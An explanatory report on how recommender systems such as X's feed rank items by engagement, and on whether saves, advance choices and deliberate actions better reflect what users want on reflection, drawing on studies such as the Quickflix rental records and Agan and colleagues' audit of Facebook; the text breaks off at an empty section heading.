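# Ranking for reflective interest: signals and objectives for recommender systems beyond impulsive engagement

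## What separates reflective from impulsive interest, and why do ranking systems confuse them?

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large collection and orders them for each person. It might choose the posts in a social media feed, the films on a streaming service's opening screen, or the next video to play. Most of these systems learn from records of what people did with earlier items, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or continuing to watch. These recorded actions are usually called engagement.

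Engagement records mix reflective and impulsive interest. Reflective interest is what a person wants to consume when they choose deliberately, or endorses having consumed afterwards. Impulsive interest is what draws a person at the moment of choice, whether or not they endorse it. Someone who means to read about pensions but spends the evening reading about celebrity divorces is interested in both, but the click log records only their interest in the divorces. Researchers and companies have therefore looked for other signals to rank by, including saved items, survey answers, stated goals and feeds that users put together themselves. How much any of these would change recommendations depends on how the ranking system uses clicks.

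### How a feed gets its order

X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to serve as an example. Its 2023 release contained the formula that turned predictions into a ranking, a first for a major social media platform according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A larger release followed in August 2026, and it includes the parameters that weigh the different signals, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the route that a post takes, but its author used AI to help read the code, so it shouldn't be relied on for fine detail.

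The system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate: how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking. Each prediction has a fixed weight. The system multiplies and adds, which gives the ranking score:

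score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability (or size) of the first response and w₁ is its weight. After some corrections, such as a discount on the fifth post from the same author, the system selects fifty posts and shows thirty-five. The extra fifteen allow for posts that later checks remove.

In X's August code, as JOPR reads it, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report minus 234. In an example with invented probabilities, a calm essay that a user will like with probability 0.15 and reply to with probability 0.005 scores 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.10. A provocative post with a like at 0.04, a reply at 0.03 and a report at 0.0001 scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.0234, or about 0.147. It ranks above the essay, although the user is almost four times as likely to like the essay. The weights apply to predictions and not to counts, so the popular claim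 that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. The weights also don't measure how much good each action does the user. They partly compensate for rarity, since a response that almost never happens needs a large weight to affect the order at all.

### Why every click counts as a preference

To train the model, engineers turn each past showing of a post into a row of data recording the user, the post, and whether the user clicked or replied. They then adjust the model until its predicted probabilities fit these rows. A click that the user regretted ten seconds later is recorded the same way as a click that opened the best article of their month. The system therefore treats clicks as preferences, whether or not anyone at the company believes they are.

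Economists call a preference inferred from what a person does a revealed preference. A stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. Reading preferences off behaviour works well as long as people mostly do what they would stand by, and if the exceptions were random, more data would wash them out. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the exceptions lean one way. Fast, emotional reactions come more often than considered ones and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict, and a system trained for predictive accuracy will lean on whatever it can predict. The output then shapes the next round of data: people react to what they see, and the system learns from the reactions. This is a position paper and brings no new measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. X's model has a short memory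 of the right kind for it. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reported in January 2026 that the part of the system that looks beyond followed accounts worked from the last 128 posts a user had engaged with. One irritable evening could supply a good share of those. (The August code also keeps a longer-lasting representation of each user, on JOPR's reading.)

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for such a gap in real feeds. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, surveyed them on 19 basic values, and used a browser extension to collect both the posts of accounts they followed and their algorithmic For You page. The followed accounts' posts reflected the users' stated values. The posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify conflicted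 with those values, according to the passages quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) broadly attributes this to a tendency to engage more with content one disagrees with. Epstein told 404 Media, more narrowly, that the meaningful mismatch was in replies, which made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on the feed.

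Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that this was no longer true. He wrote that angry replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", and claimed that a "15x boost" to the reply prediction for friends' posts had cut it by an order of magnitude. The code seems to contain a milder version of that change. It adds 15 to the base weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, quadrupling it to 20.

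The study is observational, and its questionnaire covered people's values rather than their views of particular posts. Someone who values tolerance may still endorse all the angry replies they have written. However, a second paper is consistent with the result. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between the order of posts ranked by users' chosen values and the order in their engagement feed.

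### Present bias

Timing can also make behaviour differ from considered judgement, though less visibly than outrage does. Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate rewards, so that a person makes a plan in advance and reverses it when the moment comes. The standard formal model is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which an immediate reward counts in full and every later reward is multiplied by a single factor β (beta) below 1. The full model also has an ordinary discount for each further period of delay, which the example here leaves out.

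Let β be 0.4. A documentary gives its viewer 2 units of value while they watch and 6 later, for example because they understand something they cared about. An action film gives 5 while they watch and nothing later.

| | Chosen for next week | Chosen for tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.4 × (2 + 6) = 3.2 | 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.4 |
| Action film | 0.4 × (5 + 0) = 2 | 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 5 |

The documentary wins for next week because all the rewards lie in the future and β shrinks them equally, but the film wins for tonight. With these numbers, the reversal happens whenever β is below 0.5. The viewer can sincerely plan to watch documentaries every week and watch action films instead, and the service will collect a long, consistent record that looks like that of someone who loves action films.

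Morewedge (2024), in *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short*, describes the same conflict as one between "wants" and "shoulds". Algorithms observe people at the moment of decision, so they learn the choices that gratify soonest. His example is Netflix users who put *Planet Earth* on their watchlists and then binge on *Bridgerton*. He gives no figures, but researchers have looked for this pattern in rental records from Quickflix, an Australian DVD service. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model each user as two decision systems, one impulsive and one deliberate, that share control.

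A single reversal does not prove present bias, however. Suppose the viewer comes home exhausted, so the documentary would give 0 now and 4 later. Its total of 4 is less than the film's 5, so even a viewer with no present bias would pick the film. The service would record the same behavior in both cases, but ranking the documentary a little higher would help the present-biased viewer and annoy the exhausted one.

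### Saying one thing and doing another

*Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) criticised recommender systems research for relying almost entirely on behaviour. Researchers preferred clicks to ratings, judged systems by experiments on user activity, and ignored what users said when it conflicted with what they did. The paper's most striking example comes from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's key metric was whether people watched, which could not distinguish users who got value from the service from users who were addicted to it. Users may also choose something only because they have no decent alternatives.

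When what users say they want differs from what they click on, they may not understand their own desires, in which case a system should follow their clicks rather than their words. Or they may be dissatisfied with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case following their clicks reinforces that behaviour. Both cases produce the same behavioural data, so someone has to ask users which case applies to them.

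Ekstrand and Willemsen report the strongest evidence against their own view. Xavier Amatriain, drawing on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, held that implicit signals such as clicks and viewing beat explicit ones "almost always". But the advantage Ekstrand and Willemsen describe is that users respond better to recommendations built on implicit data, and if that response is more clicking and viewing, the comparison assumes the point in dispute. They also give no estimate of how often each of their two possibilities holds. Without one, their case supports asking users and comparing the answers with behaviour, but it does not establish that the answers should take priority.

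### Plans, actions, enjoyment and endorsement

"What the user really wants" can also refer to several things that don't always coincide: what a person plans to watch, what they actually watch, whether they enjoy it at the time, and whether they endorse having watched it the next day. Someone can enjoy four episodes in a row and wish at one in the morning that they had stopped after the first. Someone can also watch a dry lecture as planned, not enjoy it at all, and still find it worthwhile. "Hate-reading", one of Ekstrand and Willemsen's examples, gives people little pleasure, and they often don't approve of it later. A chance find was never planned, but the person may both enjoy it and be glad of it. Morewedge grants that behaviour is good at revealing wants that people did not know they had.

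Platforms record users' actions in great detail. They learn about a user's plans when the user saves an item or states a goal. They have weaker evidence of enjoyment, such as a like or a film watched to the end, and usually have no evidence of endorsement unless somebody asks. Reflective interest, as defined here, includes both deliberate plans and later endorsement, which can also conflict. For example, a viewer might watch a documentary as planned, find it a waste of an evening, and conclude that the plan was wrong.

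"Reflective" is a contested standard, and deliberate answers can be wrong. People predict their own tastes badly, and they may give the answer that flatters them. They may also answer a different question from the one asked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants clearly distinguished content that draws engagement from content that an ideal feed should put first, but they also considered what other people ought to see, so their answers reflected civic opinions as well as personal interests. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* warns that users might still prefer divisive or hostile content after thinking about it. Lerman points out that exposure to a feed may reshape values over time, in which case the feed has partly shaped what a person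 endorses.

There is also a case for serving impulsive interest. The same person may plan to watch a documentary and then want an action film tonight, and it is not obvious that the plan should always take priority. Morewedge, who wants more weight on what people think they should choose, concedes that a service tuned entirely to those choices could destroy demand.

### Retention and holdouts

Companies try to address this problem with a behavioural measure, retention, which is how often or how long users keep returning to a service. If clickbait disappoints users, the reasoning goes, they will drift away, and a system that aims at retention will learn to avoid it. To measure how a change affects retention, a company keeps a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old version while everyone else gets the change. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it left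 about 1 per cent of users with a chronological one. Because the holdout is chosen at random, a lasting difference between the groups is an effect of the change.

The effect of a change on engagement can reverse over time. Morewedge reports that when Meta limited Facebook notifications to the most relevant ones, visits fell at first, then recovered and eventually grew. An experiment that ended after the first weeks would have made the change look like a failure.

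Retention is better evidence of reflective interest than a click, but it shares the problem Hunt describes, because habit also brings people back. In an experiment that Morewedge describes, researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users spent more time with their families and reported feeling better, and many stayed away after the payments stopped. Before the experiment, a retention metric would have counted these users as satisfied.

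### Three tests for a signal

Any proposed replacement for engagement has to do better than this, and one can ask three things of it.

A signal has separation if it differs between items that people endorse and items that merely tempt them. In the worked example, clicks for tonight fail this test completely because they always go to the film, while choices made a week ahead pass. Showing separation requires independent evidence of endorsement, because a signal that disagrees with clicks might be measuring reflective interest or might be noise.

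Coverage is how many users and items produce the signal, and how well a model can predict it for the rest. A ranking system must score several thousand candidates, nearly all of which the user has never seen. Clicks provide ample data for this, but survey answers are scarce, and considered judgements may be harder to predict than impulsive reactions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which reports a workshop with participants from seven major platforms, lists the quantity and quality of data among the significant barriers to using such signals at scale. A signal can distinguish reflective from impulsive interest very well among the people who answer surveys and still have little effect on anyone's feed.

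Resistance to gaming is how hard it is to raise the signal without raising the reflective interest it is supposed to measure. Once creators know that a copied link carries forty times the weight of a like, some will ask their followers to copy links. Kumari reports that X's August release left out the models that predict whether a post breaks its rules, and that X told the public this was to stop bad actors from getting round them. A platform can also game a signal, for example by rewording a survey question until the answers improve. Nobody has a reason to distort a signal that isn't used for ranking, so good results from a small research study are weak evidence of how the same signal will behave once money and reach depend on it.

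## Do watchlists and saved items show what people want on reflection?

A person who adds a documentary to a watchlist is choosing it for later, so present bias should have little effect on that choice. The watchlist may therefore record plans that don't appear in the viewing log. The same is true of reading lists, bookmarks and boards of saved images. Platforms already have this data because people save things without being asked.

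Researchers have good evidence that people choose differently when they choose in advance. It is much less certain whether they would stand by those choices, and saving an item is evidence of reflective interest only if they would.

### Films for tonight and films for next week

In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose from a mixture of highbrow and lowbrow films. Some people chose a whole series in advance, and others chose each film when its turn came. As the researchers expected, people who chose in advance picked more highbrow films. In a second experiment, with lottery tickets, people who chose in advance tended to pick more tickets for a later prize draw and fewer that paid out on the spot.

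The economist David Laibson gives figures for the film experiment in his lecture *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010). The 24 videos ranged from lowbrow films such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral* to highbrow ones such as *Schindler's List*. He reports that 66 per cent of people picked a lowbrow film for that night, 37 per cent for the following Wednesday and 29 per cent for the Wednesday after that. Figures on the popular psychology blog You Are Not So Smart (2010) match Laibson's for the two later picks. But the blog reports that 44 per cent chose a highbrow film for the first night, while Laibson's figure implies 34 per cent, and it puts the films two days apart instead of a week. In both accounts, the highbrow share rises by at least 19 percentage points between the first pick and the second.

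Present bias may not explain all of that rise, because people also choose more variety when they choose several things at once than when they choose one at a time. *Diversification bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) traced this mostly to two mechanisms. People mentally shorten the gaps between future occasions, so they expect to tire of things sooner than they will, and they treat choices made together as one set that ought to be mixed. The 1999 experiments found extra variety too. If two-thirds of people pick a comedy for tonight and everyone wants something different for the second evening, about two-thirds will then pick a serious film, which is close to what happened. The third pick is harder to explain this way, because someone who already has one film of each kind doesn't need another serious one for variety, yet the highbrow share rose again, to 71 per cent.

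A watchlist that someone fills in one sitting will probably be more varied than what they end up watching. A ranking system that inferred their taste directly from the list would overestimate how varied their taste is.

The 1999 paper ends with the question of whether choosing in advance or choosing on the day comes closer to what people "really" want. The choices alone can't answer that, but it would help to know whether people will accept a penalty or restriction to hold themselves to a plan. Laibson's lecture describes some cases where they do. In one study, 37 of 51 people with proofreading to do set themselves deadlines that carried a fine of a dollar for each day of delay. In another, a Philippine bank offered clients a savings product with a built-in commitment, and 28.4 per cent accepted. Adding a film to a watchlist involves no commitment, so it is much weaker evidence of a settled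 wish. Ericson and Laibson also point out that people can give priority to present enjoyment without wanting such a commitment or being inconsistent over time.

### The Quickflix queues

Records from Quickflix, then the second-largest online DVD rental company in Australia, let researchers compare customers' plans with their behaviour outside the laboratory. Customers on its most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee and could keep three discs at home for as long as they liked, with no late fees. Each customer ranked films in a queue, and when a disc came back, Quickflix posted the highest-ranked film that was in stock. Customers were choosing films for a later day when they ordered the queue, and then chose what to watch that night from the discs they had at home.

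Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, obtained the records of 4,474 customers on this plan, who rented 101,545 DVDs between March and June 2006. They expected customers to take longer to return films that people feel they should watch than films they simply want to watch.

The researchers used ratings from an earlier project to place the films on a scale from "should" to "want". In that project, 145 American volunteers had each rated 60 films from 1 to 7 on both qualities, with "should" meaning long-term value and "want" meaning short-term value. A film's score was its should rating minus its want rating. Volunteers whose ratings came closest to the group's average could earn a $10 bonus, which may have encouraged them to guess the common view, but five research assistants paid a flat fee produced similar scores (the correlation was 0.68). Only 500 of the rated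 films were in the Quickflix catalogue, so the researchers fitted a model that predicted a film's score from its genre, age, classification and other catalogue details, and used it to score all 17,258 films. The model explained 44 per cent of the variation in scores among the 500. The strongest "should" film was *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in Papua New Guinea, and the strongest "want" film was *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film.

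Customers held the "should" films slightly longer. When a film's score was higher by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), the same customer kept it about 2 per cent longer, or roughly six hours on an average loan of 12 days. The predicted difference between *Kokoda Frontline* and *Alien vs. Predator*, which sit near opposite ends of the scale, was 17 per cent, or a day and a half.

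The order of returns gave a more direct test. The researchers took 11,964 pairs of films in which the customer had ranked one above the other and the lower-ranked film had arrived before the higher-ranked one got back to Quickflix. Customers returned the lower-ranked film first in 12 per cent of pairs. The rate was still only 13.3 per cent when the higher-ranked film was the more "should"-like, compared with 11.3 per cent when it was the more "want"-like. After the researchers allowed for the films' lengths and for differences between customers, the gap was 1.3 percentage points. This probably understates the effect, because some customers had already watched the higher-ranked film when the other arrived and could not change their minds.

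### How much the delay proves

The effect is small partly because the measurements are crude. The scores describe what strangers thought of a type of film, but a military historian may watch *Kokoda Frontline* purely for pleasure. The records also show when discs left and came back, but not when anyone watched them, so a disc returned unwatched after a month looks the same as one the customer watched on the last evening.

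Customers could also move a worthy film down the queue before it reached them. A reader commenting on Farrell's *More on Netflix* (2004), a blog post about the same experience with American queues, noted that depressing must-watch films sink to the bottom and may never ship. The Quickflix analysis covers only films that shipped, so it excludes any that stayed in the queue.

When the researchers analysed each customer separately, "should" films stayed out longer for 55 per cent of the 3,915 customers who had rented enough to measure, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. This doesn't show that 55 per cent of customers were present-biased, because with about 26 rentals each, individual estimates are mostly noise. A tiny delay shared by everyone could produce the same figure as a strong delay in a small minority. If it is a minority, a ranking system ought to rely on watchlists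 mainly for those people, but they would be hard to identify.

The pattern is also less consistent across genres. Documentaries had the highest "should" scores of any genre, yet, other things equal, customers kept them only about 1 per cent longer, a difference that could easily be chance. They kept foreign films, which had much lower "should" scores, about 5 per cent longer. Subtitles are tiring, which would explain that result without present bias. David Edelstein, another reader of Farrell's post, wrote that when he was tired in the evening he had often chosen something gory and trashy over a subtitled classic, and still regretted it. His regret, which a rental record would not show, suggests present bias as well as tiredness.

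Milkman and colleagues found evidence against the idea that people keep "should" films because they like them more and want to watch them again or lend them to friends. Customers rented those films less often overall, and the delay was over 30 per cent larger among the 200 most popular titles. Customers might also keep a serious film at hand for the rare evening when they are in the mood for it, which would be sensible. This explanation is harder to rule out, but the researchers point out that the delay shrank with experience. For a customer one standard deviation above the average in number of rentals, the effect fell from about 2.1 per cent to 1.3 per cent. They argue that customers would have had no reason to stop if keeping the film had been sensible.

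Customers can also learn how often they are in the mood and time their rentals better, which weakens this argument. Experience had no clear effect on order reversals. In a customer-by-customer test, experience reduced the delay for 51.4 per cent of 1,900 customers. The paper reports this as statistically significant, but 1,900 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. One of Farrell's readers did describe the kind of learning the researchers have in mind. She arranged her queue so that she never had more than one "virtue" film at home, and said she watched far more classics and foreign films than before she subscribed.

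The researchers also surveyed 121 people who had at least once returned a "want" film before a "should" film they had rented earlier. Of these, 64.5 per cent said the "want" film was more appealing when they chose what to watch, 31.4 per cent said they were saving the "should" film for the right mood, and 4.1 per cent said they had kept the "should" film because they liked it so much. Milkman and colleagues count the largest group as procrastinators. But a tired viewer with no present bias would have given the same answer, and the researchers didn't ask whether people were happy with their choice.

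### From the queue to the save button

So Quickflix customers planned to watch slightly worthier films than they ended up watching. It is hard to say whether the gap would be larger or smaller on a modern watchlist. An unwatched disc took up one of the three places the customer was paying for, so a bad plan left them with fewer discs to watch. Saving a film on a streaming service takes one tap and doesn't use up a limited place, so each save is weaker evidence of a serious plan. However, a streaming service can record whether the person played the film, when they played it and how far they got.

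People who work on ranking consider saves valuable. Participants in the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* counted bookmarking among the "high-intent" engagements, along with following a producer and registering for an event, and thought that these tend to matter more for long-term retention. By this they meant that if a platform chose the weights in its ranking score to maximise retention, bookmarks would get a relatively large one. Staff of Pinterest, a service built around saving images to boards, helped to write the paper. But the public evidence the paper gives for the claim is about watch time rather than bookmarks. In 2012, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to include watch time, which reduced clicks at first and increased retention later. The paper's discussion of bookmarks doesn't report how many of them people ever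 open.

A link between saves and retention would also have other explanations. Heavy savers may be people who would have come back anyway, and according to the workshop paper, unobserved differences between users distort such estimates. The list also gives people a reason to come back, whether or not the saved items turn out to be good.

It would not take a large weight for saves to change a feed. In the invented example from X, the calm essay scored 0.10 and the provocative post about 0.147. Suppose the user would save the essay with probability 0.03 and the provocative post with probability 0.002. If the platform adds a term for saves with weight w, the essay comes out ahead when

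0.10 + 0.03w > 0.147 + 0.002w

which holds for any w above about 1.7. That is well below the weights that X's code gives to a reply and to copying a link. Copying a link is a near relative of saving, although many people copy links to send them to somebody else.

The effect on the user depends on what the platform does with the saves. Adding predicted saves to the ranking score brings in more items that people want for later. This may work well for articles that people read on the spot, but with films it may only lengthen the watchlist without changing what people watch. A service could instead put an already saved film back on the opening screen. That follows the user's own plan and changes only when they see the film, although people may still ignore a worthy film however prominently it is displayed. The service could also learn topics from the list, so that someone who has saved six films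 about the sea is offered a seventh. This lets it apply a few saves to thousands of unseen films, but if it misjudges why the person saved the six, it will carry that error into its other recommendations.

Saves also have a coverage problem. The workshop paper notes that a small fraction of users and items commonly accounts for most engagement. If saving follows that pattern, saves will be a good signal for habitual savers but a poor one for everyone else.

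### What people mean by a save

The same button serves several purposes, and they differ in what a platform can conclude when the person never opens the item.

| Purpose | Example | If the person never opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A film for the weekend | They changed their mind, forgot, or keep putting it off |
| Reference | A recipe for a large party | The occasion hasn't come up |
| Reminder | A post about a tax deadline | Seeing the title may have been enough |
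| Self-image | A very long Russian novel | They may never have meant to read it |
| Shopping | A pair of boots to compare with others | They bought a pair elsewhere, or none |

Saving an item as part of a plan fits the definition of reflective interest most closely. Saving it for reference can fit too, since the person wants the item available even if they rarely use it. Saving it while shopping may show only that the person was comparing prices.

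Saves motivated by self-image are harder to interpret. Out of My Gord's *The Psychology Behind My NetFlix Watchlist* (2018), a personal blog post, suggests that a watchlist lets us save "according to the type of watcher we think we are". This is one writer's opinion, but if he is right, such a save can itself be impulsive. The person immediately enjoys feeling like someone who watches serious films, without having to watch one. A full list might even make it easier to choose an action film tonight, because the documentary is still saved for tomorrow. Self-image may reflect what someone would like to become, but it is poor evidence that they would be glad to see the film on an ordinary weeknight.

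### What a ranking system can learn from an unopened save

To illustrate the inference with invented numbers, suppose that out of every 100 saves, 40 are plans, 30 are references and 30 are for self-image. After a month, people have opened half of the plans, a fifth of the references and a tenth of the self-image saves.

| | Saved | Opened | Unopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| References | 30 | 6 | 24 |
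| Self-image | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Total | 100 | 29 | 71 |

Before the month starts, a save has a 40 per cent chance of being a plan. If the person opens it during the month, the chance rises to 20 out of 29, or 69 per cent. If they don't, it falls to 20 out of 71, or 28 per cent. Opening a save therefore changes the estimate more than leaving it unopened does. A system that treated every unopened save as a rejection would discard 20 plans and 24 useful references along with the 27 self-image saves.

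The guess improves if the platform knows whether the person has seen the item in their list since saving it. Someone who never scrolls to the bottom of their bookmarks has not rejected the items there. If a viewer has passed over the same saved film on twenty evenings, that is some evidence about whether they still want it, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the Quickflix disc on the shelf. The viewer may have lost interest, be tired every night, or be present-biased. Only lost interest is a clear reason to drop the film.

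The service could ask people whether they still want to see a saved film, preferably in the morning rather than at nine in the evening, when an action film is one tap away. Some people would say yes to flatter themselves, so a better check would be to ask people after they watch a film whether they are glad they did. If those who had saved the film say yes more often than those who watched a comparable film on impulse, the service has evidence that saving separates reflective from impulsive interest.

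### Save-baiting

Once saves affect reach, a creator can end every caption with a request to save the post, or enter everyone who saves it in a prize draw. Creators can also make posts that are too hard to take in at one viewing. A video might show a list of twelve exercises for only two seconds, or a slide show might cram in forty tips. People save these posts because they are inconvenient to read, but at the moment of saving they look the same as a clear checklist that people will use again.

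Engagement in general can be gamed, according to the workshop paper, which gives an example from Facebook. In 2019 the company found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular US groups and pages for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already drawn high engagement. If saves carried a large weight in ranking, people could copy heavily saved posts too.

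Platforms can also inflate the signal, for example by making new subscribers add ten titles to a list before they can watch anything. Another comment on Farrell's post describes an old equivalent. The American publisher E. Haldeman-Julius sold his little blue books for 5 cents each but set a minimum order of a dollar, and the commenter suggested that this led customers to add a few worthy books to an order of guilty pleasures. The additions made the order look more high-minded, but customers didn't have to read the worthy books.

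A platform can reduce the reward for save-baiting by counting a save only if the person later opens the item. A creator would then have to bring the same person back, which is harder than getting one tap. But the signal would arrive later and cover fewer items. It would also undervalue reference material, such as a first-aid guide that someone may keep for years and be glad they never had to open.

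## Are deliberate actions better evidence than passive viewing?

Saving an item takes a little more thought than watching whatever comes next, and so do several other actions. Someone who types a search has some idea of what they want. Someone who follows an account or subscribes to a channel is asking to see more from it, and someone who writes a long comment has stopped scrolling to do so. An autoplayed video requires no decision, because it runs until the viewer stops it. A ranking system might therefore get closer to reflective interest by giving more weight to actions that take effort and less to time spent looking.

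The psychological argument for favoring deliberate actions is that people rely more on habit and gut reaction when they decide quickly. If ranking systems lean towards fast reactions, as Lerman argues, slower actions should make better training data. The most direct test so far looks at racial and religious bias, because many people show more of it in snap decisions than they would endorse.

### Films chosen in a hurry

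Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, start from a simple model of clicking. A post has a value u to the user. If its author belongs to another social group, a bias b reduces the effect of that value on the click:

log-odds of a click = u × (1 − b) for an out-group author, and u for an own-group author

In the model, b is larger when people choose fast. If a user values an own-group post and an out-group post equally, with u = 1, they click the own-group post with probability 0.73. If b is 0.1 for slow choices and 0.4 for fast ones, they click the out-group post with probability 0.71 when choosing slowly and 0.65 when choosing fast. A system that learns from the fast clicks will infer a preference for own-group posts that the user doesn't have.

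To test this, the researchers asked people to pick four films from a list of 42, each shown with a real review and the name of a person recommending it. They chose names that signal race and gender and assigned them at random, so the names carried no information about the films. They told half the participants that they had 15 minutes and that this was plenty of time. The others had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

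In the first experiment, with 981 Americans, rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender shared their race or gender. On average, films recommended by someone from an out-group were picked about 18 per cent of the time. For unhurried participants, the gap was 1.4 points in the paper's text and 0.9 in its regression table, so by either figure it more than doubled under time pressure.

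A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce this. The gap was 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 with it, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Agan (2025) has since registered a larger rerun, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, with two comparisons of 1,600 white men each and a one-minute version of the rush. The planned sample can detect a difference of 2.1 points, about the size of the effect in the first experiment. The registration had no results when it was last updated in July 2025.

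Agan and colleagues also trained a separate ranking model on each set of choices. In the first experiment, the model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group films 2.7 positions above out-group films, compared with about 1 position for the model trained on unhurried choices. In the second experiment, the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 positions, even though the choices had shown no effect of rushing. The researchers explain that a model averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and makes a small bias visible. That is possible, but a model can also pick up a chance pattern in its training data, and they trained only one model per condition. Until someone repeats the exercise on new samples, the second experiment's models are only weak evidence for an effect of rushing.

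A third experiment, in which all the participants were rushed white men, showed how a biased ranking affects later choices. The own-group gap was 0.8 points when the films came in random order and about 4.3 points when a model trained on earlier rushed choices set the order. The gap was larger with the model because people pick from the top of a list, and the model had put own-group films there.

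### The feed and the friend suggestions

The researchers then looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They compared News Feed, which ranks posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. People decide whether to like a post many times a day, but adding a friend is rarer and has more lasting consequences. In a survey of 300 users, people reported deliberating more about friend suggestions than about News Feed posts on all nine measures, although the difference on a combined index was a modest 0.22 standard deviations.

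In the audit, 662 American users logged in to Facebook and shared their screens over Zoom. Interviewers noted the apparent race of the person behind each of the first 60 posts, and the users rated each post from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see it). A subset of 436 users also rated how familiar each person in their first 60 friend suggestions was.

News Feed placed own-group posts 1.19 positions higher than out-group posts that the user wanted to see just as much. The researchers found no such advantage in the friend suggestions in People You May Know, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out one larger than about 0.19 positions. In India, where they recruited 200 users and defined the groups as Hindus and Muslims, the own-group advantage in News Feed was 1.11 positions. The estimate for People You May Know was again close to zero, but it was much less certain because there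 were so few users.

The gap of 1.19 positions out of 60 is sizable compared with the effect of users' stated preferences. A post that a user rated one standard deviation higher appeared only 1.69 positions higher, so sharing the user's race had about the same effect as a rating 0.7 standard deviations higher. The users' ratings showed almost no preference for their own group, which means this tilt did not come from what they said they wanted.

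It is harder to say whether the feed's tilt toward the user's own group came from hasty clicks. Agan and colleagues asked 104 users to show the last ten posts they had liked, reacted to or commented on. About 60 per cent of these posts came from the user's own group, compared with 50.5 per cent of the posts at the top of the feed and 44.7 per cent of those the users most wanted to see. The researchers read this as a bias that grows at each step. But about 60 per cent of all the personal posts in the audit also came from the user's own group, so people may have interacted with whatever was there.

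The two Facebook systems also differ in ways unrelated to deliberation. For example, friend suggestions can draw on mutual friends. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how either system works internally. Their results fit the view that slower decisions make cleaner training data, but the audit covers only one kind of bias. It doesn't test whether friend requests are a better guide than likes to what people would endorse in general.

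### Using quick and slow actions together

Agan and colleagues suggest that a platform could correct for haste by comparing quick actions with slow ones. Suppose a post is worth 0.50 to its reader on some scale. A quick action, such as pausing over the post, understates that value by 0.08 and gives an estimate of 0.42. A slower action, such as sharing the post after reading to the end, understates it by 0.02 and gives 0.48. If the platform knows that the quick action's bias is four times the slow action's, the gap of 0.06 between the estimates is three times the slow action's bias, so that bias is 0.02. The platform adds 0.02 to the slow action's estimate and recovers 0.50.

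This method is appealing because it doesn't need an unbiased action, but it does need the ratio of the two biases. A survey about how carefully people act is not enough to estimate that ratio, because it can only show which action they think about more. The method also assumes that deliberation always moves behaviour towards what people endorse.

### What people inside the platforms believe

Many people who build ranking systems intuitively value actions that take more effort. A common theme at the industry workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* was that active engagements are worth more for retention. Participants mentioned bookmarks and other signs of intent, as well as signs of effort. They said a long comment tends to be worth more than a short one, a repost with added text more than a bare repost, and a choice of emoji reaction more than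 a like. They also thought longer engagements were worth more, so knowing how long someone lingered on an item is better than knowing only that they saw it.

The paper's only public evidence is YouTube's move to watch time, and autoplay can increase watch time without any effort from the viewer. The move supports the claim about longer engagements but has little bearing on the claims about effort and intent. The participants may well have seen better evidence inside their companies, but outsiders can't check it.

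The comparison is difficult even inside a company, and the participants agreed that there is no settled way to find the weights that maximise retention. Testing weights by experiment takes many large, long-running trials, so a company can try only a few combinations. Estimates from past data are more precise, but they can mislead because people who write long comments, like people who save items, might have come back anyway.

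Several participants also reported finding that posts people were likely to share tended to be of lower quality, even though sharing is an active form of engagement. This was especially true of posts that had already passed through a long chain of shares. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

### Replies to posts that people dislike

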